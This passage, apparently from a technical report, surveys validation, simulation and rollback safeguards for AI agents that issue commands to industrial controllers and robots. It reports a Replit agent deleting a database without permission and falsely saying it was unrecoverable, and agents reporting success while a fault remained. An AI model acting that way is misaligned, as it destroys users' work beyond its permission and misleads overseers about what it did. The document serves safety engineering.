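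Ranges tend to be wide, as at Oldsmar, because they must cover everything the plant does in normal operation. Engineers can store a narrower range for each recipe, such as 75 °C to 85 °C for one that runs at 80 °C, which would reject the mistaken 96 °C.

Even a value within the allowed range can cause trouble. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) presents a simulated chemical plant for testing AI agents. Agents may set its reactor temperature anywhere from 325 K to 340 K (about 52 °C to 67 °C), but the researchers point out that staying within these limits does not guarantee a safe result.

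A rate check also needs the current setpoint. With a limit of 5 °C per command, the change from 80 °C to 96 °C fails and the intended 81.6 °C passes. An agent could still reach 96 °C in four steps of 4 °C, and might well try this after a rejection, so the limit should apply to the total change over a period such as an hour. The check also blocks some correct commands, for example when an operator wants to heat a cold tank.

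Alternatively, the controller can accept the new setpoint but move toward it slowly. At 0.2 °C a minute, the contents take 50 minutes to heat from 80 °C to 90 °C, compared with 20 minutes at the earlier example's 0.5 °C a minute. The command is still wrong, but the operator has 30 more minutes to notice.

### Why an interlock check needs the machine's state

Taukoor and colleagues consider an operator who types "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat interface for a PLC. The machine has a light curtain, a safety sensor that detects when something interrupts its beams. If the beams are clear and the other safety conditions hold, the interlock allows the command. If something blocks a beam, the speed has to be zero, even though the operator typed the same command.

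They prove that no method can settle such a case from the text alone. Write σ(*c*, *s*) for the correct answer to command *c* in machine state *s*, and take two states that require opposite answers:

σ(*c*, *s*₁) ≠ σ(*c*, *s*₂)

A method that sees only *c* gets the same input in both states. If it always gives the same answer, it is right in one state and wrong in the other. If it picks randomly, giving the first answer with probability *q*, the expected number of correct answers is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 out of two. A more capable model has the same problem, because its input still lacks the fact that determines the right answer.

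To test what models do when they have that fact, Taukoor and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combines one command with two machine states that require opposite answers. In 12 pairs, only one value differs between the states. For example, the rules allow "Switch the heater on" when the mixing tank is at 40 °C but not when it is at 92 °C.

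Four open-weight models had to allow or deny each command. They received the command alone, then the command with the machine's rules, and finally the rules and the current state as well. The researchers asked each question five times and scored the most frequent answer. A pair counted only if the model got both states right:

| Decision by | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
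| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Rule evaluator (ordinary program) | Not tested | Not tested | 15 of 15 |

Models solved three pairs without the state by luck, since the inputs were identical within each pair and the models' answers varied between attempts. With the state, three models improved, but Llama still denied 94% of commands. When the researchers swapped the two states in each pair, Mistral Small correctly reversed both answers in 14 pairs, which suggests that it was using the state values.

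Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading here. The full test had 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied every command and got 33 cases right, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and got 17 right. Mistral Small looks much better by that measure, but neither model could tell a safe state from an unsafe one.

The same rules defined the correct answers, so the rule evaluator's perfect score shows only that the rules and state contained enough information to decide, not that the rules would keep a real machine safe. Taukoor and colleagues wrote most of the rules themselves and took only those for the filling station from a real control program. They never ran the commands on real or simulated equipment, and the state values they supplied were always complete and current. All four models are small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Stronger models would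 probably score higher when they have the state, but the proof also applies to them.

Models also do worse than ordinary code on simple limits. On 35 commands that asked for a value outside the allowed range, Mistral 7B denied 8 when it wasn't given the limits and 32 when it was. A program that compares two numbers would have denied all 35. General content filters can't replace such checks. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands. It therefore seems best to let the model translate the operator's words and have ordinary code read the machine's state and apply the rules.

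An interlock check can still pass a wrong command. It lets the agent heat a full tank to 96 °C if no rule forbids it, and it can be wrong if a sensor gives a false reading, as at Milford Haven. The controller still needs its own interlocks to respond to whatever happens after the command, and even those depend on working equipment. In the plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, an interlock can signal a gas vent to open fully, but a partly blocked vent still releases too little gas.

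### Simulating the result

A simulation can reveal harmful effects that no rule covers. It needs a model of the process, its current readings and control settings, any active faults, the proposed command with its timing, and the limits the result must stay within. Vyas and colleagues pass all of this to the digital twin in their system for responding to equipment faults. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a temperature setpoint that is numerically valid but unreachable because the plant's cooling is already at full capacity.

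In one OperAItor test, a drum that collects liquid from a distillation column was leaking, and an agent without a simulation check lowered the drum's level setpoint. The new value was within the allowed range, but it made the controller draw more liquid out of the leaking drum. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with about 46 minutes when no agent intervened. An agent with a simulation check instead reduced the plant's throughput and raised a temperature setpoint in the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

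The software has to decide which simulated results to accept. One check in OperAItor measures how close the process comes to a limit. For the tank, with a normal temperature of 80 °C and an interlock at 120 °C, the margin at temperature *T* would be

*m* = (120 − *T*)/(120 − 80)

which is 1 at 80 °C and 0 at 120 °C. The check simulates 30 minutes and rejects a command that lowers the smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. Here that means any command that takes the tank above 88 °C. If the setpoint were 96 °C, the tank would reach 95 °C after 30 minutes and the margin would fall to 0.625, so the check would reject the command.

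The four checks would compare like this for the tank:

| Check | Information it needs | An error it stops | An error that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed range of 60 °C to 100 °C | The new setpoint and the limits | 115.2 °C after a repeated increase | 96 °C |
| At most 5 °C per command | The current setpoint as well | 96 °C in one step | 96 °C in four steps |
| Interlocks | Current readings and the rules | Heating an empty tank | Heating a full tank to 96 °C |
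| Simulation | A model of the tank, its condition and the acceptable results | Heating the contents until they spoil | A harmless but unintended temperature |

If the operator says "five percent" instead of the intended "two", the new setpoint is 84 °C rather than 81.6 °C. This is within the range and only 4 °C above the old setpoint. The tank is full, and the simulation correctly shows that nothing spoils, so the command passes every check. The right change to the wrong tank can also pass. These checks only test whether a command is allowed, so catching such errors requires comparing the command with what the operator meant, as in a read-back.

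### Proposing, simulating and revising

When a check rejects a command, an agent can propose another. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, built this into a loop:

1. A monitoring agent notices that the plant has left its normal operating limits.
2. An action agent proposes a change.
3. A simulation applies the change to a model of the plant.
4. A validation agent accepts the result or reports which limit it breaks.
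5. After a rejection, a reprompting agent adds the reason to the next request, and the action agent tries again.

If no proposal passes within a fixed number of attempts, a simpler controller or a person takes over.

The study first tested the loop on abstract state machines, which are maps of a system's possible states and the permitted moves between them. The agent had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation. On machines with 4 to 25 states, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always found a valid route within five revisions. Their first attempts were right 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the size of the machine. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, got 25% of its first attempts right on machines with 20 or 25 states and reached 30% after revisions. Models often proposed a route that the check had already rejected, despite instructions to avoid it. The simulation in this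 test only followed the route on the map, so the results are weak evidence of how the loop would perform on physical processes.

The second test used two small laboratory heaters, one of them continuously cooled by a fan. The agent had to set the power of each heater to keep their average temperature at a target. The software checked whether the average would move closer to the target and whether each power was between 0 and 0.3 watts. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 was off target by an average of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a conventional feedback controller. On a digital twin, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21 degrees, respectively. GPT-4o and the other language models did worse than GPT-3.5 on the twin.

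The models were also poor at predicting temperatures. In one comparison, a model predicted a temperature 30 seconds ahead and was 3.3 degrees too high. Some of its calculations ignored heat loss, and others treated the whole period as a single step. A simulation check should therefore run ordinary simulation code rather than ask a language model to estimate the result.

The OperAItor tests compared several checks on a larger simulated plant with newer models. They covered 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. With GPT-5 nano as the agent, the results were:

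| Check | Plant stops, deciding every 5 minutes | Time per decision | Plant stops, deciding after new alarms or signs of a fault | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond valid format and range | 9 | 21 s | 7 | 8 s |
| A second call to the language model | 11 | 29 s | 6 | 20 s |
| Simulation | 5 | 167 s | 7 | 118 s |
| Written rules | 5 | 42 s | 5 | 28 s |
| Written rules and simulation | 6 | 143 s | 7 | 99 s |

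The written rules check whether trusted measurements support the action, and whether the agent has named the hazard, has the authority to act, and has followed the procedure. *ADMITBench* (2026), which describes these rules, argues that a correct diagnosis does not by itself justify the action an agent recommends. The agent that lowered the level in the leaking drum shows the danger of judging an action only by the problem that prompted it.

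These results are only weak evidence that written rules can do as well as a simulation in a fraction of the time, because the researchers ran each combination once and differences of one or two stops could be chance. With Mistral 7B, the plant stopped seven times whichever check they used. With Qwen3 8B, it stopped eight times with written rules, one more than with no check. The difference was clearest with the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, where written rules cut the number of stops from 13 to 7. Using a second call to the same model as the check instead raised the number to 15, probably in part because a model that proposes a bad action is likely to make the same error when reviewing it.

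In both studies, the agent was pursuing the right goal, but after a user error, the agent in the loop may be pursuing the wrong one. If the operator asks for 96 °C by mistake and the check rejects it because the contents spoil at 90 °C, an agent that revises its proposal might settle on 89 °C. That value passes the check, but the operator did not ask for it, and it is still far from 81.6 °C. When a person supplied the rejected value, the agent should report the reason for the rejection and ask what they want.

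### When the simulation lacks the fault

In the OperAItor tests, the simulation was an exact copy of the plant, including its faults. A real digital twin is unlikely to be as accurate. If the simulation had not included the leak, it would probably have shown the drum settling at the lower level, since all eight of the plant's control loops settled normally in tests without faults. The command that stopped the plant early would then have passed the check.

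Xia also found that the approach depends on an accurate digital twin, and tested it only in laboratories and simulations. He suggests combining simulation with monitoring during operation and formal checks on the commands. Formal checks could stop a forbidden command even if the simulation wrongly predicts a good result, but they would not find a leak that nobody has recorded.

Monitoring can find some of these faults after the command starts. Vyas and colleagues recommend comparing the simulation with the real process during slow changes, such as a gradual temperature ramp. Suppose the simulation predicts that the tank will warm by 0.5 °C a minute, but the tank warms by 0.8 °C a minute. After five minutes it will be 1.5 °C hotter than predicted, and the software can pause the change while someone investigates. Monitoring works for the tank, but it would detect a fault too late for the spray-coating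 robot.

### When the plant changes after the check

A correct check can be out of date by the time the controller acts. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides to restart a conveyor. While the command waits for confirmation, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. If nothing checks the line again, the command can start the conveyor while the operator is working on it.

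Checking again just before sending the command helps, but some risk remains if the software checks a copy of the plant's state, because the copy always lags slightly. In their main experiment, D'Agati and colleagues paused a simulated line within 200 milliseconds after the agent submitted its command. The command still took effect on the paused line in 567 of 1,100 trials when the software checked a copy, and in none of 1,100 when the controller checked its own state in the same scan that carried out the command. A scan is one pass through the cycle in which a PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. In this experiment, a scan ran every 10 milliseconds.

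The researchers chose the timing to provoke the problem, so 567 in 1,100 is not the rate to expect in normal operation. They also analyzed a production log from a job shop. After a one-minute wait, 14% of decisions made the moment a machine became idle were out of date, compared with fewer than 1% of other decisions. After an hour, the share ranged from 5% to 43%, depending on how the shop scheduled its work. A command that waits a long time for approval therefore needs a new check, even if nobody remembers changing anything.

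The operator might also pause the line and restart it before the command arrives. A check of the line's current state would find nothing wrong because the line is running again, but the jam or its removal may have changed what the agent should do. The controller can detect this with a counter that goes up every time the line's state changes. The agent sends the count from the earlier check with its command, and the controller executes the command only if the count is still the same. In 1,000 trials with a pause and restart, a check of the current state let 285 commands through, while the counter stopped them all.

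The counter should cover only what the command depends on. Between 37% and 100% of valid commands failed when it also counted changes in three fast, unrelated signals, but none of 800 failed when it counted only changes in the line's state. The method also protects only information that the controller holds. If a command depends on a recipe in a separate planning system, the controller has only a copy of it, and the gap remains. D'Agati and colleagues used only software controllers, so they have not shown how the method performs on a physical machine.

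### When the check takes too long

In the laboratory test with two heaters, each power setting was meant to run for 30 seconds, but the agent took 34 seconds on average, and up to 73, to choose the next one. The heaters kept warming or cooling in the meantime, so the readings no longer matched what the agent expected, and it needed more revisions. On the digital twin, where the researchers paused the simulated heaters while the agent worked, choosing a setting took 12 seconds on average. The OperAItor tests also paused the plant, so the table of plant stops leaves out any harm from the delays. When GPT-5 nano made decisions after new alarms or signs of a fault, the simulation took 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions, so a faster language model would have saved little time.

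A slow check mostly just delays an ordinary command, because the plant stays as it was until the command takes effect, but it can ruin the batch when the command is an undo. In the earlier example, the tank's contents spoil after 20 minutes and a correction takes six minutes to take effect. If an alarm at 86 °C alerts the operator after 12 minutes, the correction takes effect at 18 minutes, just in time. If the software first spends 167 seconds on a simulation before restoring the old setpoint, the correction takes effect at almost 21 minutes and the contents spoil. A 42-second rule check would still leave enough time to save them.

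The software could avoid that delay by simulating the undo along with the original command. When the operator asks for the old setpoint back, the software would then need only a quick check that the tank still matches the conditions used in the simulation.

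## Restoring settings and control programs

When a wrong command gets past the checks, rolling back to the earlier settings is usually the quickest remedy. This works only if someone saved those settings, and it can do new damage if a colleague has changed one of them since.

### The rollback procedure

A reliable rollback begins before the command takes effect:

1. Read every setting the command will change and save its value. If this fails, don't carry out the command.
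2. Write the new values and save those too.
3. Read the settings back and watch whether the process responds as expected.
4. Keep the new values if the result is right. Otherwise, write the old ones back and check them again.

For the tank, the saved record would read "Tank 1, temperature setpoint, old value 80 °C, new value 96 °C". Without the 80, software would have to work backward from 96, and lowering 96 °C by 20% gives 76.8 °C because the percentage now applies to a larger number. In general, raising a value by a fraction *p* and then lowering it by the same fraction leaves

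(1 + *p*)(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*²

of the original, which is 96% when *p* is 0.2.

If an agent mistakenly raises an 80 °C setpoint by 20%, restoring the saved value returns it to 80 °C even if the increase was capped or applied twice. Dividing the current setpoint by 1.2 works only if the full increase was applied exactly once. If the controller had capped the setpoint at 95 °C, the division would give 79.2 °C. If the agent had applied the increase twice, the division would only lower the setpoint from 115.2 °C to 96 °C.

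Saving the old value takes little extra work. The tool that Hofmann and colleagues built for relative changes already reads the old value to calculate the new one, so it would only need to store what it read. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical changes to a fixed script instead of the agent. The script would record who changed what and create an "undo file" with the original state or the exact operation that restores it.

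If the software crashes after changing a value but before saving the old one, the old value is lost. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for databases by saving the affected rows, making the change and recording which rows are new in a single transaction, so either all of these steps take effect or none do. It rejects any request it cannot reverse. A write to a PLC normally has no such transaction, so the software has to save the old value before making the change.

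### Tools that carry their own undo

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each tool that changes something into three steps. The *prepare* step saves everything the undo will need, the *execute* step makes the change, and the *reverse* step restores the earlier state. In the paper's example of deleting a database, the prepare step copies the database's structure and contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterward. For a PLC program, the prepare step would save the running version and the reverse step would reinstall it.

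The system can run the reverse step without calling the language model, so the undo is more predictable than one an agent improvises. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, have no reverse step. The system marks these and delays them until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished.

In a test on a cluster of cloud services, an agent built 12 tools for making changes, each with a working reverse step. Agents using these and 13 read-only tools completed 63 of 71 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an unrestricted command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the list of tools, which suggested what to check, so the result is not evidence that undo raises success rates. Their system deletes the saved data when a session ends. In a plant that would often be too early, because a fault can stay hidden for weeks.

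When an agent has made several changes, software should normally reverse the last one first. Suppose the agent raises a setpoint from 80 °C to 96 °C and then to 100 °C. To undo both changes, the software should write 96 and then 80. If it reversed the earlier change first, it would write 80 and then 96, leaving the setpoint 16 °C above its original value even though both writes succeeded.

Sagas, the 1987 scheme for long database jobs, run their compensating transactions in the same reverse order. With machines, the order can also matter for safety. If the agent turned on the cooling water and then started the heater, the undo should stop the heater before it shuts off the water.

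Undoing a change also requires permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a rule permitting an action should automatically permit a compensating action to undo it if the conditions for the original action stop holding. An agent allowed to install a program version could then remove it without waiting for an engineer. The design works less well when several agents act at once, because reversing one agent's action may require coordination with the others. The paper proposes detecting conflicts between agents but doesn't specify how.

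### When a colleague has changed a setting since

Suppose an operator asks the agent to make tomorrow's recipe 20% hotter, meaning 2%, and to adjust the other settings to match. The agent changes three settings, and a colleague later changes one of them again:

| Time | Who | Setting | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent | Temperature | 80 °C | 96 °C |
| 10:00 | Agent | Hold time | 60 min | 40 min |
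| 10:00 | Agent | Stirrer speed | 100 rpm | 120 rpm |
| 10:20 | Colleague | Hold time | 40 min | 50 min |

At 10:30 the operator notices the mistake and asks for undo. The software can handle the request in three ways:

| Method | Temperature | Hold time | Stirrer speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore everything | 80 °C | 60 min | 100 rpm |
| Restore only values nobody has changed since | 80 °C | 50 min | 100 rpm |
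| Ask about the conflict | 80 °C | 60 or 50 min, depending on the answer | 100 rpm |

The right hold time depends on why the colleague chose 50 minutes. If 40 minutes seemed too short for a batch at 96 °C, then 50 minutes was chosen for the wrong temperature, and a batch at 80 °C still needs 60. Restoring everything gives the right recipe in that case, while restoring only the unchanged values gives a combination that nobody designed. But if a new raw material needs 50 minutes at either temperature, restoring only the unchanged values is right, because restoring everything would erase a correct change.

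The log is identical in both cases, so software that reads only the log cannot choose the right setting in both. It has to ask someone, preferably the colleague, because the operator may not know the reason either. A useful question for the operator would be "The hold time was 60 minutes, the agent set 40, and your colleague set 50 at 10:20. Restore 60 or keep 50?"

There is time to ask if the recipe runs tomorrow. If the tank is already heating, the software should restore the temperature setting at once and ask about the hold time while the tank cools.

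To find conflicts, the software compares each setting with the value the agent wrote, but this misses some of them. If the agent set the stirrer to 120 rpm and a colleague changed it to 110 and back, the values still match, although a counter of changes would reveal the edits. A colleague who sees the 120 rpm and plans around it leaves no trace. The setting can also change between the comparison and the restoring write, so ideally the controller would do both in the same scan.

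Rolling back an error can also leave copies of it in place. In one test by Lyu and colleagues, an agent repaired three cloud services that were running faulty software versions. Before it reached one of them, a second agent had copied the faulty version into a new test service. Both agents reported success, but the copy remained faulty. In a plant, a second agent could similarly copy the 96 °C setting into another recipe before anyone restores the first. When a value changes, CoAgent notifies every agent that has read it, so that each can correct any work based on the old value. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent received such a notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

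### What full restoration erased

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published experiments on these conflicts in files and databases. In the first set, an agent edited a text file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterward, and software then tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways. They used four versions of the file, which differed in character set and line endings, and all four gave the same results:

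| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file as it is | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

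If the software couldn't save the old file first, it withheld the agent's edit.

Merging looks best here, and it worked because the two paragraphs did not depend on each other. It is less suitable for a recipe. Temperature and hold time are also separate entries, so a merge would accept 80 °C for 50 minutes without checking whether the two values belong together.

Checking only that an undo has restored the original state can miss the loss of later work. In SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its original state, but the colleague's row was gone. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend checking separately that the mistaken change is gone and that later legitimate work has survived.

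A conditional undo, which restored the old value only if the row still held what the agent had written, did better. It worked when nobody had touched the row and when a colleague had edited a different one. When a colleague had edited the same row, the undo left the colleague's value in place. The same rule would suit a setpoint. If an agent had changed it from 80 to 96, the undo would write 80 only if the controller still held 96.

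With Git, a version control system for program files, the undo command went back one version. If a colleague had saved a newer version in the meantime, this removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk. Like "lower it by 20%", "go back one version" is a relative command, so its result depends on the starting point. An operator who wants an earlier PLC program should name the exact version.

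In another Git test, the agent saved a version while a merge of two lines of work was unfinished. The undo restored all the files but not the markers that recorded the unfinished merge. A control program can have the same problem if software restores its text but not the step the program had reached in a sequence.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often rollback fails in practice. The changes also happened one after another, and nobody edited a file during the undo, as someone easily could in a control room.

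### Restoring a control program

A PLC program usually exists in at least two places, as project files on an engineer's computer and as the version running in the controller. The two can differ if someone has edited the program directly on the controller, so the plant needs a copy of the running version before an agent edits anything. Version control can then store each later version with its author, date and reason, so that an engineer can compare any two versions line by line.

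A known-good backup is a version that has run the plant successfully, which the latest backup may not have done. It should include the settings, the hardware configuration and the operator screens, since a program may not work with screens or settings from another version. If operators have tuned 30 setpoints since March, reinstalling the complete March project may overwrite all 30 with the old values. It is safer to save the current state first, even if it is faulty, so that someone can reverse the restoration.

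The label "known-good" also has to be attached to the right file. *SemaPLC* (2026), a system in which agents write PLC code, tracks which version has passed its checks and whether it delivers that version. Without this tracking, an agent could test one version, make a last small edit and install the untested result.

According to *Trace2ST* (2026), PLCs often run programs whose source code has been lost, although the plant continuously records the controller's inputs and outputs. In the paper, a language model writes a new program from those records, runs it, compares its behavior with the recording and revises it up to three times. Such a program may be a useful starting point for an engineer, but it can reproduce only what the recording contains. The data would not show an interlock that never tripped during the recording.

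Many controllers let engineers change a program while the machine runs. On Rockwell's Logix controllers, a common family of PLCs, the engineer first sends the edited lines to the controller, which stores them beside the original lines and keeps running the originals. The engineer then switches to the edited lines with a test command, and can switch back with an untest command if the machine doesn't run correctly. If the edit works, the engineer makes it permanent, and the controller discards the original lines.

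The controller's built-in rollback procedure, which lets a user test an edit and then withdraw it, would suit an agent well, with a person deciding when to make the edit permanent. But the test runs on the real machine, so a wrong edit can move equipment before anyone withdraws it.

Withdrawing an edit restores the program's instructions but not its data. Counters keep their counts, and a PLC normally keeps the last value of an output until an instruction changes it. If the edited lines switched on a motor that the original lines do not control, the motor can keep running after the engineer restores the original.

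The undo button in engineering software is different from restoring settings or a control program, and confusing the two could cause serious problems. In FactoryTalk Design Studio, a program for writing control projects, the button reverses edits to the project's files, according to Rockwell Automation's *Undo and Redo project edits*. It is disabled while the user is working in a tab connected to a live controller, so it cannot reverse anything done there.

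According to the manual, repeated undo can take a project offline. If an engineer enters the controller's address, installs the project, connects to the controller and then selects undo several times in a tab that isn't connected, one of the undo steps can clear the address and break the connection. Selecting redo several times restores it. The controller would normally keep running its program, but the engineer would lose the live view of it, perhaps when something had gone wrong.

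Actions started through Microsoft Copilot, the AI assistant in the same software, need two undo commands. The first tells Copilot what the user wants, and only the second reverses the action. Importing certain project files, pulling in colleagues' changes or restoring an earlier version clears the undo history, so an engineer who restores the wrong version can't reverse that with the undo button.

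### How well agents recover from their own errors

Even when a backup exists, an agent may wrongly report that recovery is impossible. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using the coding agent of the software company Replit when it deleted a database without permission. The agent told him that the database could not be restored, but saved checkpoints later reversed the deletion. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had made up the answer and that the company now has it search the documentation first.

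If an agent wrongly reports that a control program cannot be recovered, an operator who believes it might rewrite a program that is still intact in a backup. A list of saved versions would be a better safeguard than a better-informed agent, provided that ordinary software produces the list and operators can open it without the agent.

Agents also rarely try to restore an earlier state on their own. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that operate desktop software, when put into a faulty state, returned to the state before the error. One leading open-weight agent did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Instructing agents to restore a given earlier state raised success by an average of 17.86 percentage points.

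In one study, a restoration counted as successful only if the screen matched its earlier state and the remaining steps of the original task then led to the original result. This test catches hidden differences, such as a changed configuration file, that a screenshot wouldn't show. Plants could do something similar by running the next step of a sequence, where that is safe, instead of only reading the settings back.

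Poor recovery can be worse than none because an agent may continue as if it had restored the old state when it hasn't. When Bang and colleagues added recovery to complete tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 70.3% to 71.8%, while the open-weight agent fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With two runs each, both differences could be due to chance.

Systems that restore the state for the agent have achieved much larger gains. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, record an agent's files and conversation before each decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier point, and the system restores both and adds a note on what went wrong. They tested this on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4 and then removed one part at a time:

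| What happens when the agent gets stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| The system restores files and conversation and adds a note | 87.8% |
| The same, without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| The same, without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| The same, without the note | 51.2% |

The version that restored the conversation but not the files did worse than having no recovery. The agent's memory returned to an earlier point but the files did not, as if an agent had forgotten that it had heated a tank.

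One task shows why a saved copy is better than a reconstruction. The agent had to catalog image files, including six that had been deliberately damaged, without altering any of them. Because of a wrong option, its program overwrote all six with valid images. One version of the agent carried on and made new damaged files, but it failed because their contents didn't match the originals. Another version restarted from the beginning each time, which recovered the six files but discarded finished repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point before the overwrite, kept its repairs and completed the task.

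Recovery was less reliable once a run had already failed. AgentRewind recovered 30% of 50 failed runs, compared with 8% for agents that simply continued.

PLANARIAN restores running programs and databases as well as files. Saving the state added only 1% to 3% to the time needed for system and database administration tasks. Guo and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded actions, so it doesn't show that agents notice their errors. In a video game, where an agent could see that it had failed and try again from a saved point, its score was 15 times as high.

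STRATUS, a system of agents for cloud services, follows a rule called "transactional no-regression", which *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes as a rollback mechanism. That review found that evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that rollback is the rarest capability.

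Some harm can't be undone by restoring a saved state, so the agent has to work out another remedy. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (April 2026). In one task, an agent had posted employees' data in a public chat channel and had to limit the damage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on its own, but did better when it drafted ten plans and a small model trained on people's preferences picked one. They estimated that people would prefer the resulting recovery to the unaided one 67% of the time, compared with 61% when the plan was chosen using a written list of criteria.

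These figures measure which recovery people preferred, not how often the agent repaired the harm. People also disagreed about what makes a good recovery. When two of them judged the same pair of plans, their agreement scored 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overall, they favored quick, targeted repairs over thorough ones. A maintenance engineer and a production manager might also disagree, so a plant should probably decide its recovery priorities before an incident.

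### Why these results do not transfer directly to plants

The software tests relied on conditions that are rare in a plant. AgentRewind restores one folder of files and cannot reverse anything outside it. PLANARIAN freezes the agent's programs while it saves them, but operators cannot pause a reaction this way. It also assumes that no one else changes the part of a remote service that the agent uses, which is rarely true of a PLC.

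An agent that fails a software task 26 times has used little more than computing time, whereas 26 attempts at a batch could use up 26 tanks of material. On the engineering tasks, the agent also learned after each failed attempt which requirement it had missed first. Operators usually get no such message and may learn of a wrong setting only from a spoiled product.

These tests also differ from cases of user error because the instruction was right and the agent made the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to judge 95 failed runs, so the exact numbers are uncertain. In 35 runs, the model judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the restoration. A mistaken instruction has the same effect. If the software restores 80 °C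 and the agent then resumes its task with "raise the temperature by 20%" still in its instructions, it will set 96 °C again. The undo therefore has to cancel the instruction as well as its result.

The results apply best to recipes and programs that the plant hasn't used yet, since those are still only data. Once the equipment has acted on them, the speed of the software matters much less. *Cordon* (2026), another system that reverses agents' actions, takes a median of 4.17 milliseconds to perform a rollback, but a tank that has reached 96 °C and cools by 0.2 °C a minute takes 80 minutes to return to 80 °C.

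## Returning the physical process to a working state

After restoring a setpoint, people or software still have to bring the equipment and material into a state from which the control program can continue, because restoring the setpoint does not move a workpiece back along a conveyor or take glue off a panel. They can run a robot's steps in reverse, resume the program at a point that matches the machine's current state, or go forward to a different state that is good enough.

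### Running a robot's steps in reverse

People who fit a part wrongly often take it off and try again. Laursen, Ellekilde and Schultz (2018), in *Modelling reversible execution of robotic assembly*, let assembly robots do the same with a programming language whose programs run both forward and backward. When a step fails, the robot runs the program backward, which partly takes the product apart, and then runs it forward again.

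To undo a sequence of commands, a controller has to reverse the effect of each command as well as the order. Suppose a robot closes its gripper on a screw and then lifts it. To undo this, the robot has to lower the screw and then open the gripper. A controller that only reverses the order would lift the arm and then close the gripper, so the robot would not let go of the screw. Most commercial robot controllers worked this way in 2014, according to *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks*. They offered backward stepping mainly as a debugging aid, and they skipped branches in a program or could not reverse them.

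The newer language automatically works out how to reverse a simple movement. When reversing an operation requires different steps, the programmer writes them, for example by pairing "insert screw" with "remove screw". Some commands have no obvious reverse. Reversing a command to press on a part with a given force could mean pulling with the same force or just moving the arm back to where it started.

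*Reversible Execution for Robustness in Embodied AI and Industrial Robots* (Lanese, Schultz and Ulidowski, 2021) reports a test in which a robot assembled 100 units of each of two industrial products without a break. The robot made 22 errors, and reverse execution corrected 18 of them, or 82%. It therefore needed help about once in 50 assemblies instead of once in nine. With only 22 errors, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 93%.

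The robot recovered when it failed to grasp a screw, when a peg missed its hole and when a screw was out of line. After dropping a tube, it returned to the step where it takes a tube from the feeder and picked up a new one. It did not recover when the gripper's air hose caught on the platform and pulled the gripper out of position. It also could not correct the error when a screw went in at an angle and shifted a bracket, because it had no means of detecting the shift.

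The researchers also put finished products back into the machine and ran the whole program backward to take them apart. This worked every time, but both products were made of parts that a robot can separate. Cutting and welding cannot be reversed. *A Software Structure for Control and Monitoring of Flexible Automation*, a thesis on reversible robot programs, gives painting as another example, which a robot can repeat but cannot undo.

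In a study of 13 industrial cases that Lanese and colleagues cite, about 76% of the operations were reversible, many of them only through a different physical action. A robot can back up only as far as the last irreversible step. If such steps occurred at random, the chance of getting back through five operations would be

0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25

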